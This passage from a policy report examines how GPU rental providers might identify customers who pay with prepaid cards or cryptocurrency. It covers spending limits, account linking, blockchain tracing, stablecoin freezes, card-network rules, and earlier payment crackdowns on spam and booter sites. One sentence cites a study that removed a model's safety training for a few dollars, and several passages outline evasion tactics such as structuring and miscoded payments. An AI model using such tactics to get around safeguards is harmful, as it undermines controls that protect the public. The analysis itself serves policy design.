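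European limits are far lower. Under the anti-money-laundering directive that member states had to apply from January 2020, an issuer may skip identity checks only on a card that holds no more than €150, and a single online payment from such a card may not exceed €50. Acquirers may accept anonymous cards from outside the EU only if the cards meet equivalent standards, and a member state can ban anonymous cards. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 keeps the €150 ceiling but limits the exemption to cards that can't be reloaded.

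GPU credit is an online purchase, so in Europe the €50 limit applies. That buys around twenty hours on one H100 at current prices. Runpod's $100 minimum for each prepaid payment, presumably adopted to deter fraud, is already too high for an anonymous European card, but a $500 American gift card meets it. Refusing anonymous prepaid cards therefore mostly closes a gap in American law. The refusal matters most at American providers, because many American gift cards work only at American merchants.

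### What a $500 card buys

The effect of a prepaid limit depends on the rental price of chips, which changes quickly. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals from specialist clouds, and a median of $3.53 among advertised prices. The two figures cover different sellers and dates, so the gap isn't a discount. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *GPU.net*, recorded $2.15 on a marketplace, although the fastest version of the chip appeared unavailable when they tried to rent it.

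At $2.74 per H100-hour, a $500 prepaid card rents one H100 for 182 hours, or about a week. Reaching the threshold in the November 2026 export rule takes about 760 H100s. Renting that many for a 730-hour month costs about $1.5 million, which would take roughly 3,000 cards.

| Hourly price of an H100 | Chip-hours for $500 | 760 H100s for a month | $500 cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.15 (marketplace price, Nanos and colleagues) | 233 | $1.19 million | 2,390 |
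| $2.74 (completed rentals, EconoTimes) | 182 | $1.52 million | 3,040 |
| $3.53 (advertised median, EconoTimes) | 142 | $1.96 million | 3,920 |

Buying 3,000 prepaid cards in a month would mean buying about a hundred a day. American shops have reason to stop selling to one person at twenty, since twenty $500 cards reach the $10,000 limit. Paying with the cards would also leave 3,000 separate payments in the provider's records. Anyone serious about computing on that scale would instead use a shell company, which can sign a contract and pay by bank transfer.

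Fine-tuning an existing model can cost less than $100. It means continuing the model's training on a smaller set of examples so that it behaves differently or learns a specialty. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters in 24 hours on a single GPU. At $2.74 an hour, a day on one H100 costs $66. Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model in 30 minutes on one GPU, which would now cost less than $2 on an H100. At the expensive end, DeepSeek put the cost of turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000, or nearly 600 of the $500 cards.

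A limit on prepaid cards therefore affects customers who spend between a few dollars and a few thousand. For these customers, capping the amount is much weaker than refusing anonymous cards. Even a European-style ceiling of €150 would leave enough for a small fine-tuning job, and most jobs that strip out safety training would fit under almost any ceiling a government could plausibly set. A provider that wants to identify the customers running these jobs has to refuse anonymous cards completely, including for the first ten dollars. Even a complete refusal would miss people who use their own computers, since a job this small can run at home.

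The amount of computing that a fixed dollar limit allows also changes with rental prices. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the price index for an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, enough to raise what $500 buys from 76 chip-hours to 179. Prices can rise within weeks, too. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, cites a trading platform on which the H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7. Egan and Heim want the government to reassess their computing threshold periodically. It could review a prepaid limit in the same way, or set the limit in chip-hours.

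### Splitting a purchase across accounts

Any spending limit would encourage structuring, or splitting payments to stay under the limit, as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports did. A provider can easily catch a customer who loads many cards onto one account, because it already totals each account's spending. A customer who opens many accounts is harder to spot, because the provider has to link the accounts first.

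Providers start with the payment when they look for accounts held by the same customer. A processor can usually tell a merchant that two accounts have used the same card number without revealing the number, and Genesis Cloud refuses a card that another customer has already registered. Using a new prepaid card for each account defeats this check, and virtual cards make it less reliable. Prepaid cards make additional accounts easy to open, which is a reason to limit them in addition to the missing name. If every account needs a payer with a matching identity, someone who wants fifty accounts needs fifty people willing to lend their names, any of whom may later talk to an investigator.

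A provider can also link accounts by how they behave. They may share an internet address, a browser, a phone number or a login key, or start the same software within minutes of each other. Machines that train one model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, so heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated accounts is strong evidence of a common owner. Password breaking leaves no such evidence, because each machine can search its own share of the possible passwords without contacting the others.

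Linking accounts produces many false alarms because split accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to people hiding a larger purchase. A test that detects 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Students on the same course are likely to be wrongly flagged, since they use one university network and run the same exercise on the same evening. Adding linked accounts together when applying the limit, and asking for identification only if the total is too high, would be a better response than closing them all.

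When a customer spreads the work over several companies, each sees only its own part. Egan and Heim ask the US government to publish guidance on what competing providers may tell each other under antitrust law. Without such guidance, a small provider has little reason to take the legal risk of sharing information.

Someone who opens ten accounts to stay under a provider's limit has usually broken only its terms of service, because the American offense of structuring concerns cash. Export law is stricter. It forbids acts intended to evade its requirements, which would include splitting a rental to stay below the November threshold.

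### Customers without a bank card

These rules burden legitimate customers who lack a suitable card. The World Bank's 2025 *Global Findex* estimated that 1.3 billion adults had no account with a bank or a mobile-money service, but few of them are likely to rent an H100. The rules matter more for students and researchers who have an account but can't use it abroad. In 2022, several Nigerian banks cut the amount customers could spend in foreign currency on an ordinary card to $20 a month, which would pay for about seven hours on one H100 at today's price. Many Nigerians turned to virtual dollar cards from local financial apps, and these cards are usually prepaid. Russians have been unable to use their domestic Visa and Mastercard cards abroad since March 2022.

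These customers fail several checks at once. Their issuers don't support address matching, their cards are labeled prepaid, and their payments come from countries that fraud filters already flag as risky. A provider loses very little by turning them away. A student who spends $30 a month isn't worth a manual review, so a bare ban on anonymous payment would probably lead companies to refuse more people than the law required.

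A low-value exemption is the simplest remedy. An account that stayed below, say, 50 chip-hours a month could pay by any method. That would cover most coursework, but also a good deal of fine-tuning and some scams, because harmful jobs can be as small as harmless ones. The exemption is defensible if the rule is meant for larger users and small abuses are handled by other measures, such as responding quickly to complaints, but it would defeat a rule meant to catch small abuses.

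Spending tiers work better for the range above that. Providers already have them, such as Runpod's cap of $80 an hour on new accounts, but they raise the limit based on payment history. They could raise it based on identification instead. A customer with a prepaid card would start in the lowest tier and move up by showing a passport, without getting a different card. The provider would lose the bank's confirmation that the payer and the customer are the same person, but would still have the customer's name, which is most of what an investigator needs. This system costs money to run, and the provider has to store copies of passports or pay another company to do so.

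Some customers can get GPU access through an institution. A university can hold the account, pay by invoice and give its students access through their university logins, so that the provider deals with one identified payer and the university knows who used what. The US government's pilot National AI Research Resource gives free computing time to researchers whose applications it approves. Neither route helps someone who works alone. In sub-Saharan Africa, accepting mobile money might help such people more than any exemption would. The World Bank reports that 40 percent of adults there had a mobile-money account in 2024. Operators generally have to identify their account holders, so a provider could trace a payment to a named person without requiring a card or bank account.

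## Limiting or tracing cryptocurrency payments

A mobile-money payment can be traced to an operator that has identified its customer. Some cryptocurrency payments can also be traced to a named person, depending more on how the coin reaches the compute provider than on which coin is used. Any limit on anonymous cryptocurrency payments would have to account for these routes.

### How the money reaches the provider

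The simplest way for a provider to accept cryptocurrency is through a payment company that converts the coins to dollars and passes the dollars on. In the United States, such a company has heavier legal duties than a card processor. According to Debevoise's (2019) summary of FinCEN guidance, ordinary payment processors can avoid registering as money transmitters if they work through settlement systems open only to regulated institutions. Cryptocurrency processors generally can't use those systems, so they must register, run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious transactions.

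A law requiring processors to identify every payer would cover many GPU providers by regulating a few companies. Currently, though, a processor's main customer is the merchant. In 2021 BitPay paid $507,375 to settle a case with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions. BitPay had screened its merchants but had not used the location data it held on their buyers, so it processed 2,102 payments from people in sanctioned places such as Iran and Crimea. The payments totaled about $129,000, an average of $61 each, so many were probably as small as a first purchase of GPU credit.

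A provider can also receive coins directly in its own wallet. If the customer pays from a hosted wallet, the company that runs it is the money transmitter and the customer is its account holder, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory*. So the law already requires the wallet company to know who the payer is. But the provider sees only a transfer from an address that the company may use for thousands of customers, and only the company's internal records link the transfer to one of them.

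If the customer pays from a self-custody wallet, there is no custodian to ask who they are. FinCEN does not treat people as money transmitters when they use their own wallets to buy goods or services. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, trace this position to 2013, when FinCEN chose to regulate exchangers and administrators of virtual currency but not ordinary users. A GPU company selling its own service is ordinarily not regulated as a money transmitter either. A new law would therefore have to require the provider itself to identify the payer.

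Some cryptocurrencies are designed to hide transactions. Monero conceals the sender, the recipient and the amount, and Zcash can do so with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a payment is valid without revealing its details. An exchange that sold the coins may know who bought them, but it can't trace them to a GPU provider. Only the provider could reliably connect the payment to a name, by identifying the customer at sign-up.

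### Screening where the coins came from

Address screening is the mildest control, and it leaves every payment route open. Since 2018 OFAC has published wallet addresses alongside some of the names on its sanctions list. Companies such as Chainalysis sell much longer lists of addresses that they attribute to thieves, scammers and illegal markets. Before crediting the customer's account, the provider or its processor checks the sending address against these lists. A simple check searches only for the address itself, while a more thorough one traces the money back and might find that 8 percent came from a hacked exchange two transfers earlier.

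American providers already have a reason to screen, because OFAC can penalize a company for dealing with a sanctioned person even if the company didn't know the person was sanctioned. Screening requires a subscription or a fee per check, plus someone who can judge doubtful results. Small providers often have no such person, so they will usually rely on their payment processor.

Lists of criminal addresses always lag behind criminal activity. Chainalysis first estimated that criminal addresses received $24.2 billion in 2023, and a year later *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the figure to $46.1 billion. Nearly half of the later total was missing from the first estimate, and much of that money would probably have passed a screen at the time. Levin (2025), Chainalysis's chief executive, told a Senate committee that known criminal addresses accounted for 0.14 percent of activity on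 public ledgers, a share that is likely to rise as more addresses are identified.

Screening can also flag innocent people. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer that pools many users' coins to obscure who owns which. Somebody then used it to send small sums to the publicly known wallets of celebrities, who could not refuse them. A provider that rejected any trace of sanctioned money would have had to turn those people away. Providers therefore need to ignore sanctioned money below some minimum share, and a careful criminal can try to stay under it.

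Even accurate screening checks only the money's history, so a Chinese company that buys stablecoins with ordinary revenue will pass, as will a person renting GPUs for a first scam.

### How tracing groups addresses

A wallet can create a new address for every payment, so a label on a single address soon stops being useful. Tracing companies try to work out which addresses share an owner. Bitcoin makes this easier because a wallet holds separate amounts, like banknotes, and has to spend each one whole.

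Suppose a customer has 0.003 bitcoin at address A and 0.004 at address B, and owes a provider 0.006. The customer's wallet spends both amounts in one transaction, sending 0.006 to the provider and the rest, minus a fee, to a new address C that it also controls. The transaction needed the keys to both A and B, so one person probably holds both. Analysts call this inference the multi-input heuristic. To infer that C also belongs to the customer, they must guess which amount was the payment and which was the change. A round number, for instance, is more likely to be the payment.

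Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, measured how well such guesses work. They collected 35.26 million past transactions in which the owner had later revealed the change address, for example by spending from C and A together. They tested 26 rules for spotting change. Most made few mistakes, but a typical rule found only 10 to 30 percent of the change addresses. At low error rates, a machine-learning model that combined the rules found twice as many change addresses as a simple vote among the rules.

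A few mistakes can cause large errors because grouping is cumulative. If one transaction wrongly links a customer to an exchange, the software merges everything it has attributed to either of them. This happened with Möser and Narayanan's model even though they had set it to avoid false links, and they had to add rules that blocked suspicious mergers. They also found that typical studies, such as estimates of money flowing from darknet markets to exchanges, are off by at least 11 to 14 percent if they don't fully account for grouping. Some users create false links on purpose by joining strangers in a shared transaction, which breaks the assumption that one person holds all the keys.

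Möser and Narayanan had to take their test cases from the ledger itself, so wallets that reuse addresses were overrepresented. Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, had better evidence, because European law had required cryptocurrency companies to report which addresses were theirs. Among the reported addresses, the heuristic never grouped addresses from different companies, and it grouped 71 percent of the address pairs that belonged together. But one large company accounted for this result, and real groups also contain addresses that nobody has reported.

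When the researchers assessed whole groups, precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44. About a third of the addresses in a company's group were known to be its own, and the group contained less than half of the company's addresses. The true precision would be higher if the companies had left some addresses out of their reports. For some companies the method failed almost completely. Müller and colleagues want prosecutors and judges to consider this unevenness before treating a group as grounds for suspicion, seizure or conviction.

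Commercial tracing companies add their own research to such rules, and their labels appear to be more reliable. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with records that police had seized from a mixer and two darknet markets. Accuracy ranged from 24.54 to 94.85 percent, depending on the service and the measure, and false positives were below 0.5 percent. A match is therefore strong evidence of a link to a service, but the lack of a match does little to rule one out. The sample was only three services, though, and adding a second tracing company's data showed that the results are hard to generalize.

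These results for Bitcoin are weak evidence about stablecoins, which are more convenient for buying GPU time. Most stablecoins circulate on Ethereum, Tron and similar networks, where each address has a running balance and normally sends money alone, so tracers have no combined inputs to analyze. They look instead for patterns such as one address repeatedly supplying others with the coins they need for transaction fees.

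AI agents may make it cheaper to trace cryptocurrency transfers. *AMLBench* (2026) tests them on 24 security incidents from 2018 to 2025. It leaves unrelated transfers in the data and hides the laundering labels, so an agent has to decide which transfers to follow. Every case starts with a known incident, but a GPU provider that receives an ordinary $50 payment usually has no reason to suspect it.

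### Restricting what the provider accepts

A stricter provider could accept cryptocurrency only from exchanges that identify their customers. It could check whether the sending address is labeled as belonging to an approved exchange, but address labels contain errors. An exchange's own checkout would work better, because the customer logs in to approve the payment and the exchange confirms it. Someone has to decide which exchanges qualify and keep the list current. Customers with self-custody wallets would have to move their coins to an exchange first, which takes time and involves a fee. The rule fails when an exchange checks identities carelessly or when a customer uses somebody else's account. In the second case, as with a borrowed card, the payment leads to a real person who isn't the customer.

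A provider that wants to keep serving customers who hold their own wallet keys can ask them to identify themselves and prove that they control the wallet. The customer shows a passport, then either signs a message from the provider with the wallet's key or sends a small agreed amount from the address. Software can check a signature almost for free, so most of the cost is in the identity check. Without the passport, a signature proves only that somebody has the key. Even with it, the customer may have received the coins from someone else a minute earlier, or someone else may also have the key. Customers of exchanges can't sign because the exchange holds the keys, so the provider would need another method for them.

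A provider can easily refuse privacy coins, since it chooses which coins to accept at checkout, and several large exchanges have already stopped trading Monero. But the ban achieves little, because a customer can exchange Monero for a stablecoin before paying. Customers can also pass ordinary coins through a mixer. *Anonymity Technology in Virtual Assets*, from George Mason University, treats techniques that make common coins harder to trace separately from coins with built-in anonymity. A provider that refuses privacy coins therefore also has to screen the other coins it accepts.

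The strictest control is to refuse cryptocurrency altogether. This needs no tracing software, and it removes the provider's easiest anonymous payment method, leaving prepaid cards as the main way to pay anonymously. But it turns away honest customers without a usable bank card, and cryptocurrency companies that keep most of their money in stablecoins. Some other customers will get around the refusal by paying a reseller in cryptocurrency. The reseller buys GPU time with its own bank account, so the provider identifies the reseller rather than the user. If ordinary providers refused cryptocurrency, they would send business to crypto-native providers, whose customers expect to pay in coins.

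### How stablecoin issuers freeze money

The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze funds even when the payer has not been identified. The coin is a program on a blockchain that keeps a table of balances. The issuer holds a key that can add an address to a blocked list. The program then rejects transfers from that address, so the holder keeps the balance but can't spend it. Some issuers can also destroy the frozen units and create new ones, for instance to repay a victim of theft. Nobody can do this with Bitcoin, which has no issuer.

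AMLBot, a company that sells compliance checks, reports that Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, froze about $3.3 billion at more than 7,000 addresses between 2023 and 2025. Circle, the second largest, froze about $109 million at 372 addresses in that period. Tether often acts on police requests, while Circle usually waits for a court order or a sanctions listing, which probably explains much of the difference. Tether's freezes averaged around $450,000 per address, so they mostly concern thefts and large frauds, and a wallet holding $50 for GPU time is unlikely to attract attention.

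A freeze would also do little about a rental that has already begun. By the time an investigator identifies the wallet, the provider or its processor has the coins and the customer has the credit. Freezing the provider's address would block money from all its other customers. Freezes are more useful against a wallet used for repeated payments, such as one that funds a scam every month. They can also harm honest users. If an issuer blocks someone's money by mistake, that person has to persuade the issuer to release it and may have no regulator to turn to.

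### The law in late 2026

The main international standard is the travel rule, which requires a financial institution sending a transfer to pass on the names of the sender and the recipient. The Financial Action Task Force extended the rule to cryptocurrency companies in 2019, with a recommended threshold of no more than $1,000. By mid-2025, the task force counted 99 jurisdictions that had passed or were passing laws to apply the rule. Financial companies send the names to each other separately from the public ledger, so a GPU provider would learn the payer's name only if its own payment company passed it on.

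In the European Union, the rule has applied to transfers of any size since December 2024. When coins arrive from a self-custody wallet, the recipient's cryptocurrency company must collect the sender's name, and above €1,000 it must assess whether the wallet belongs to its own customer. That test makes sense when customers move their own savings, but when a buyer pays a GPU provider, it shows only that the money came from someone else. The company then has to decide how much more information to request.

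The American threshold remains $3,000. In October 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed that institutions keep records of international transfers of $250 or more, and FinCEN separately proposed the same threshold for the travel rule. The agencies withdrew both proposals on November 9, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The proposals had drawn nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned that the change would burden small institutions and push people who send money home toward less supervised services.

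The agencies also dropped wording that would have named cryptocurrency in the rules, but this does not exempt cryptocurrency companies. Boucher, Fisch and colleagues (2020) noted that the wording was consistent with guidance FinCEN had already issued, and that guidance did not depend on the proposal.

A month earlier, FinCEN had withdrawn another proposal, which mattered more for self-custody wallets. *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) would have made banks and money service businesses report, record and verify certain transactions with such wallets. They would have had to keep records, including the other party's name and address, for transactions starting at $3,000 and file reports for those starting at $10,000. A processor that received $5,000 for a GPU provider from a self-custody wallet would probably have had to record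 who sent it. Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* had already reported the proposal's end in August 2024, but the formal notice came on October 5, 2026. On the same day, FinCEN (2026) withdrew a proposal to impose special requirements on transactions involving mixers. It described both decisions as part of the Trump administration's deregulation.

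The US is adding rules for stablecoins. In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins used for payment, which requires issuers to be able to block and freeze illegal transactions. The act takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after the agencies finalize their regulations, whichever comes first, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The Treasury was still proposing rules in September, according to NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, so the January date applies.

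On April 8, FinCEN and OFAC jointly proposed anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties for stablecoin issuers (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). In June, regulators proposed that issuers identify customers much as banks do. This duty would cover only people with an account at the issuer, not those who deal with it only through the coin's smart contract (PolicyRisk, *Stablecoin Issuers Now Face Bank-Style ID Checks*). Most people get stablecoins from an exchange or another person, so the issuer would still not know who they are.

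The European Union goes further from July 2027, when its new anti-money-laundering regulation bars cryptocurrency companies from keeping anonymous accounts or handling coins that hide transactions, such as Monero. The ban applies to these companies, so people may still have self-custody wallets. A GPU provider that sells only its own computing is not a cryptocurrency company, so the regulation would not stop it from accepting Monero directly into its own wallet. The main effect on GPU rental is that the provider couldn't use a European exchange to turn the Monero into euros.

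| Measure | Standing in December 2026 | Effect on a $50 GPU payment from a self-custody wallet |
|---|---|---|
| US record-keeping and travel rules | In force from $3,000 | None |
| Proposal to lower those thresholds to $250 | Withdrawn in November 2026 | None, had it passed |
| US proposal on self-custody wallets | Withdrawn in October 2026 | None, had it passed |
| GENIUS Act | Takes effect January 18, 2027 | The issuer must be able to freeze the coins |
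| EU travel rule | In force | An EU payment company must collect the sender's name |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | Applies from July 2027 | An EU payment company can't offer anonymous accounts |

### Financial privacy

People who defend anonymous payment argue that buying something legal shouldn't create a file that a company or government can search years later. A GPU rental can be sensitive, for example when a journalist transcribes leaked recordings or a company tests an unannounced product. Identity files also leak. In 2025 the exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy the details of nearly 70,000 customers, including account balances and images of identity documents. Such leaks are especially dangerous for people who own cryptocurrency, because a robber who knows a victim's name and balance can force a transfer that no bank can reverse.

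Critics reply that paying on a public ledger is a poor way to protect privacy. A bank shows an account's records to its staff and to officials with legal authority, whereas anyone can read a blockchain, and its entries are permanent. A customer who pays by card reveals four digits of the card number to the provider, but one who pays from an everyday wallet reveals its address, and with it the balance and full payment history. The provider can connect these to the customer's email address. A competitor that learns which wallet a start-up uses could estimate its spending on GPUs.

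The ledger can also help reveal the internet address a wallet's owner connects from. Most wallets ask a company's server whether a payment has gone through. *Time Tells All* (2025) showed that someone observing internet traffic can link a wallet to an internet address by comparing the timing of those requests with the times on the ledger. At first, an expected 97.66 percent of matches were false, but the rate fell to 1.47 percent when the researchers excluded a small group of very active users and compared three transactions.

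These weaknesses are also a reason to be careful with identity checks. Anyone who can link a name to a wallet address can see every payment that address has made or will make, whereas only the bank can see the payments made with a card number. The 2021 executive order would have required providers to store both the customer's name and wallet address. Better tracing would make stolen records more revealing, because it would connect the named address to the owner's other addresses. Möser and Narayanan describe this tension between law enforcement and ordinary users' privacy as inherent to cryptocurrency.

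If only the exchange or payment processor held customers' names, as already happens with cards, a thief who broke into the GPU provider would not get them. A more ambitious version would use zero-knowledge proofs. A regulated company would check a customer's passport and issue a digital credential, which the customer could use to prove to any provider that they had been checked, without showing who they were. A court could still order the issuer to reveal the name. Providers and regulators in many countries would have to accept the same credentials, and people could lend them out, as they do cards. The system would also not protect dissidents whose own government could order the issuer to name them.

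## Using card networks to enforce the rules

Compute providers with no legal duty to identify their customers may still need to accept cards, because many people buying $50 of GPU credit want to pay that way. Visa and Mastercard could therefore require GPU rental firms to check their customers. The card networks already set conditions for gambling sites, pharmacies and other businesses that accept cards, and those conditions apply in most countries. To keep accepting cards, a provider in Iceland would have to comply as well as one in Texas, without a new law in either place.

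### How a network's rule reaches a merchant

Visa and Mastercard generally contract with banks, not merchants. A merchant signs with an acquirer, the bank that lets it accept cards, and promises to follow the network's rules. When a merchant breaks them, the network fines the acquirer, which usually recovers the money from the merchant or closes its account. Many small GPU providers reach their acquirer through a processor such as Stripe, which must follow the same rules and may add its own.

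The acquirer gives each merchant a four-digit merchant category code based on its main business. Drugstores have the code 5912, for example, and software shops have 5734. The issuer receives the code with every payment request and can use it in deciding whether to approve the payment.

For some kinds of business, the acquirer must also register the merchant with the network. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) has separate requirements for online gambling, adult content, pharmacies, cryptocurrency sellers and several others. Visa (2024) has comparable rules for what it calls high-integrity risk activity. The fees are modest. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* lists Mastercard's charges as $1,000 a year per merchant, plus two cents per transaction and 0.10 percent of sales. A GPU provider that sold $1 million of credit a year in $50 purchases would pay about $2,400.

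Merchants considered risky pay more to accept cards. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reported that a payment company serving high-risk merchants might charge 10 percent of sales or more, compared with under 2 percent for an ordinary shop. Such companies also commonly held back a tenth of a merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover disputes and fines. These terms would hurt a GPU firm with thin margins on rented or borrowed hardware much more than the registration fee would.

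Mastercard publishes a scale of fines for wrong category codes, though it applies only in Brazil. An acquirer pays up to 10,000 reais for a first offense involving less than 5 million reais of sales, and up to 600,000 reais for a fourth offense within a year involving more than 30 million. The top fine is at most 2 percent of the sales. The greater threat to an acquirer is that the network can revoke its right to sign merchants.

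Merchants have more to fear from MATCH Pro, Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, which acquirers search before they sign anyone. When an acquirer drops a merchant that it has found to be questionable, it has five days to add the merchant to the list. The list also covers a company's owners, so starting a new company under the same directors shouldn't help. A listing lasts five years, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine. A merchant listed for poor card-data security can get off early by fixing the problem. For others, about the only way off early is to show that the acquirer added them by mistake.

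### What a GPU rental category would need

No merchant category code is specific to GPU rental. An acquirer would probably use 7372, which covers programming and data processing, or 4816, which covers computer network and information services. Web hosts and many software companies have the same codes, so an issuer that wanted to scrutinize GPU payments couldn't tell them apart from website subscriptions from the code alone.

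The networks could ask for a new code, which requires approval under an international standard, or they could keep the existing codes and require registration by activity. Mastercard requires acquirers to register some file-storage sites, which it calls high-risk cyberlockers, even though these sites use code 4816 like ordinary web hosts. Networks can also extend a category by changing their own rules. Checkout.com's help page *What changes is Visa making to its rules for high-risk investment products?* describes Visa's plan to extend requirements that already covered cryptocurrency to binary options, contracts for difference and some other products from October 18, 2026.

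Card networks would find it harder to define the category than to create it. If it covered only firms whose main business is GPU rental, it would burden specialists such as Runpod and miss Amazon, which rents out far more chips. If it covered every firm that sells GPU time, it would include companies that run a customer's photo through an AI model without letting the customer choose the program. It might be better to cover firms that let customers run their own software on chips above a set performance. The networks could borrow that threshold from the total processing performance (TPP) figures in US export rules.

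The rule would also have to apply to customers who don't pay by card. Otherwise, a provider could check only its card customers' identities, and anyone who wanted to stay anonymous would pay in stablecoins. Card networks can't see those payments, but they can require providers that accept cards to check every customer. Mastercard did something similar in 2021, when it told acquirers that adult sites must verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads content or appears in it, including many people who never used a card on the site.

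Someone would have to check whether providers complied, for example by opening an account, adding $10 from a prepaid card or a wallet, and seeing whether the provider asked for identification. Such tests are cheap, but someone needs a reason to run them. Drug companies and software makers paid for test purchases in the campaigns against counterfeit goods because they were losing sales. In GPU rental, the obvious complainants are rival providers and government agencies. A card network would have reason to distrust complaints from rivals, and government involvement would weaken the claim that the rules are merely a private contract.

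### The few banks behind spam

The idea that payment is a good place to apply pressure owes much to research on junk email. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced everything a spam seller needs to make money. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, sorted the sites by the business behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. With a card issuer's help, they identified the acquirer for each of 76 orders.

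Only 13 banks processed payments for the researchers' orders. Three of them handled payment for more than 95 percent of the goods advertised in the spam, and one bank in Azerbaijan handled over 60 percent. These shares assume that all of a seller's sites used the same bank, because the researchers did not order from every site. Their orders supported that assumption with two exceptions.

A seller who lost a web address could buy another for under a dollar. Replacing an acquirer took days or weeks, and the researchers found no middleman who would open an account in less than five days. They kept ordering from the main sellers for four months afterwards and saw only one new bank. They suggested that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of online payment to blacklisted banks. They thought a few test purchases could keep the blacklist current faster than sellers could find new banks.

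Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing those banks would not necessarily end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam doesn't sell goods directly. The finding is also hard to apply to GPU rental. Spam sellers depended on three banks because few others would knowingly accept them, whereas almost any bank will accept a company that rents out computers. A similar bottleneck would appear only if the card networks made GPU rental risky for acquirers.

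### What happened when banks closed the accounts

In 2011 Visa classified the pharmacy codes as high-risk, required acquirers taking on new online merchants of this kind to have $100 million in equity, and increased its fines. Around the same time, owners of drug and software brands began making test purchases and complaining to the networks, which passed the complaints to the acquirers. McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the spam study, measured the effect. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 40 operations, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. The 429 successful orders went through 30 banks. The researchers paid only with Visa cards, so the study provides little evidence about Mastercard.

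Merchant accounts that drew a complaint almost always went out of use within 30 days. The study compared 48 such accounts with 185 that had stopped working without a complaint. After a complaint, the seller's next payment went to a different bank in 69 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent without one. But nearly the same share of sellers could no longer take payments at all, 21 percent with a complaint and 18 percent without. So complaints mostly forced sellers to switch banks. This was expensive because a bank could keep the revenue it had held back, sometimes more than $1 million.

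Complaints disrupted sales of pirated software more than sales of drugs. One manufacturer had complained about all the software sellers and kept complaining as they opened new accounts. After a complaint, 6 of 16 software accounts were not replaced, compared with 4 of 32 drug accounts. These numbers are small, but sellers' messages support them. One seller wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the software operations had closed. The drug trade was bigger and richer, the complaints against it were less thorough, and most sellers carried on.

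The sellers who survived found ways around the rules, and GPU firms could use some of them. In 2010, about 90 percent of drug payments carried the correct code. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, sellers and their payment companies began to label payments as groceries or cosmetics, and by the last two months of the study about 70 percent had the wrong code. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. A GPU firm could call itself a web host, which would be accurate under today's codes. But it has to advertise its chips, so a tester can find it.

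Two sellers of pirated software kept their accounts by dropping the products of the company that was complaining. They could keep selling other pirated brands because only a brand's owner could file a complaint about that brand. A GPU rule that relied on complaints would need to specify who may file them.

Some drug sellers demanded a photo ID to keep out test buyers, and one marketer said that only about 10 percent of orders then went through. This is a single complaint from someone who earned commission on those orders, and people buying medicine without a prescription have more to hide than most people renting a GPU. Still, it helps explain why a GPU provider wouldn't want to be the first to ask customers for ID.

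### Attack sites and the move to Bitcoin

Booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, are a closer comparison for small GPU accounts. These attacks flood a website or a gamer's home connection with traffic to knock it offline. Customers pay perhaps $10 to $300 a month, use the service through a web form, and prefer not to give their names.

In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) analyzed leaked or publicly visible records from three booters, which are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks. At the two that accepted PayPal, 15 and 23 percent of registered users became paying customers. At the third, which took only Bitcoin, less than 2 percent did. The third site had also received a lot of press coverage, which may have attracted people who were only curious, but 42 of its 225 support requests mentioned wanting to pay with PayPal.

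The researchers then worked with PayPal to cut off the sites' payments. From April 2014 they watched the payment pages of 60 sites for about six weeks, then began reporting the sites' PayPal accounts, which PayPal froze. They analyzed the 23 stable sites that had been able to use PayPal at least half the time beforehand. Accounts lasted 7.8 days on average before the reports began, since PayPal was already closing some, and 3.1 days afterwards. The share of time when a site couldn't take PayPal rose from 20 to 63 percent. Seven of the 23 sites closed, and most of the others turned to Bitcoin or other alternatives. Some hid their web addresses from PayPal, and others made customers ask for payment instructions by message, which put off buyers who expected instant access.

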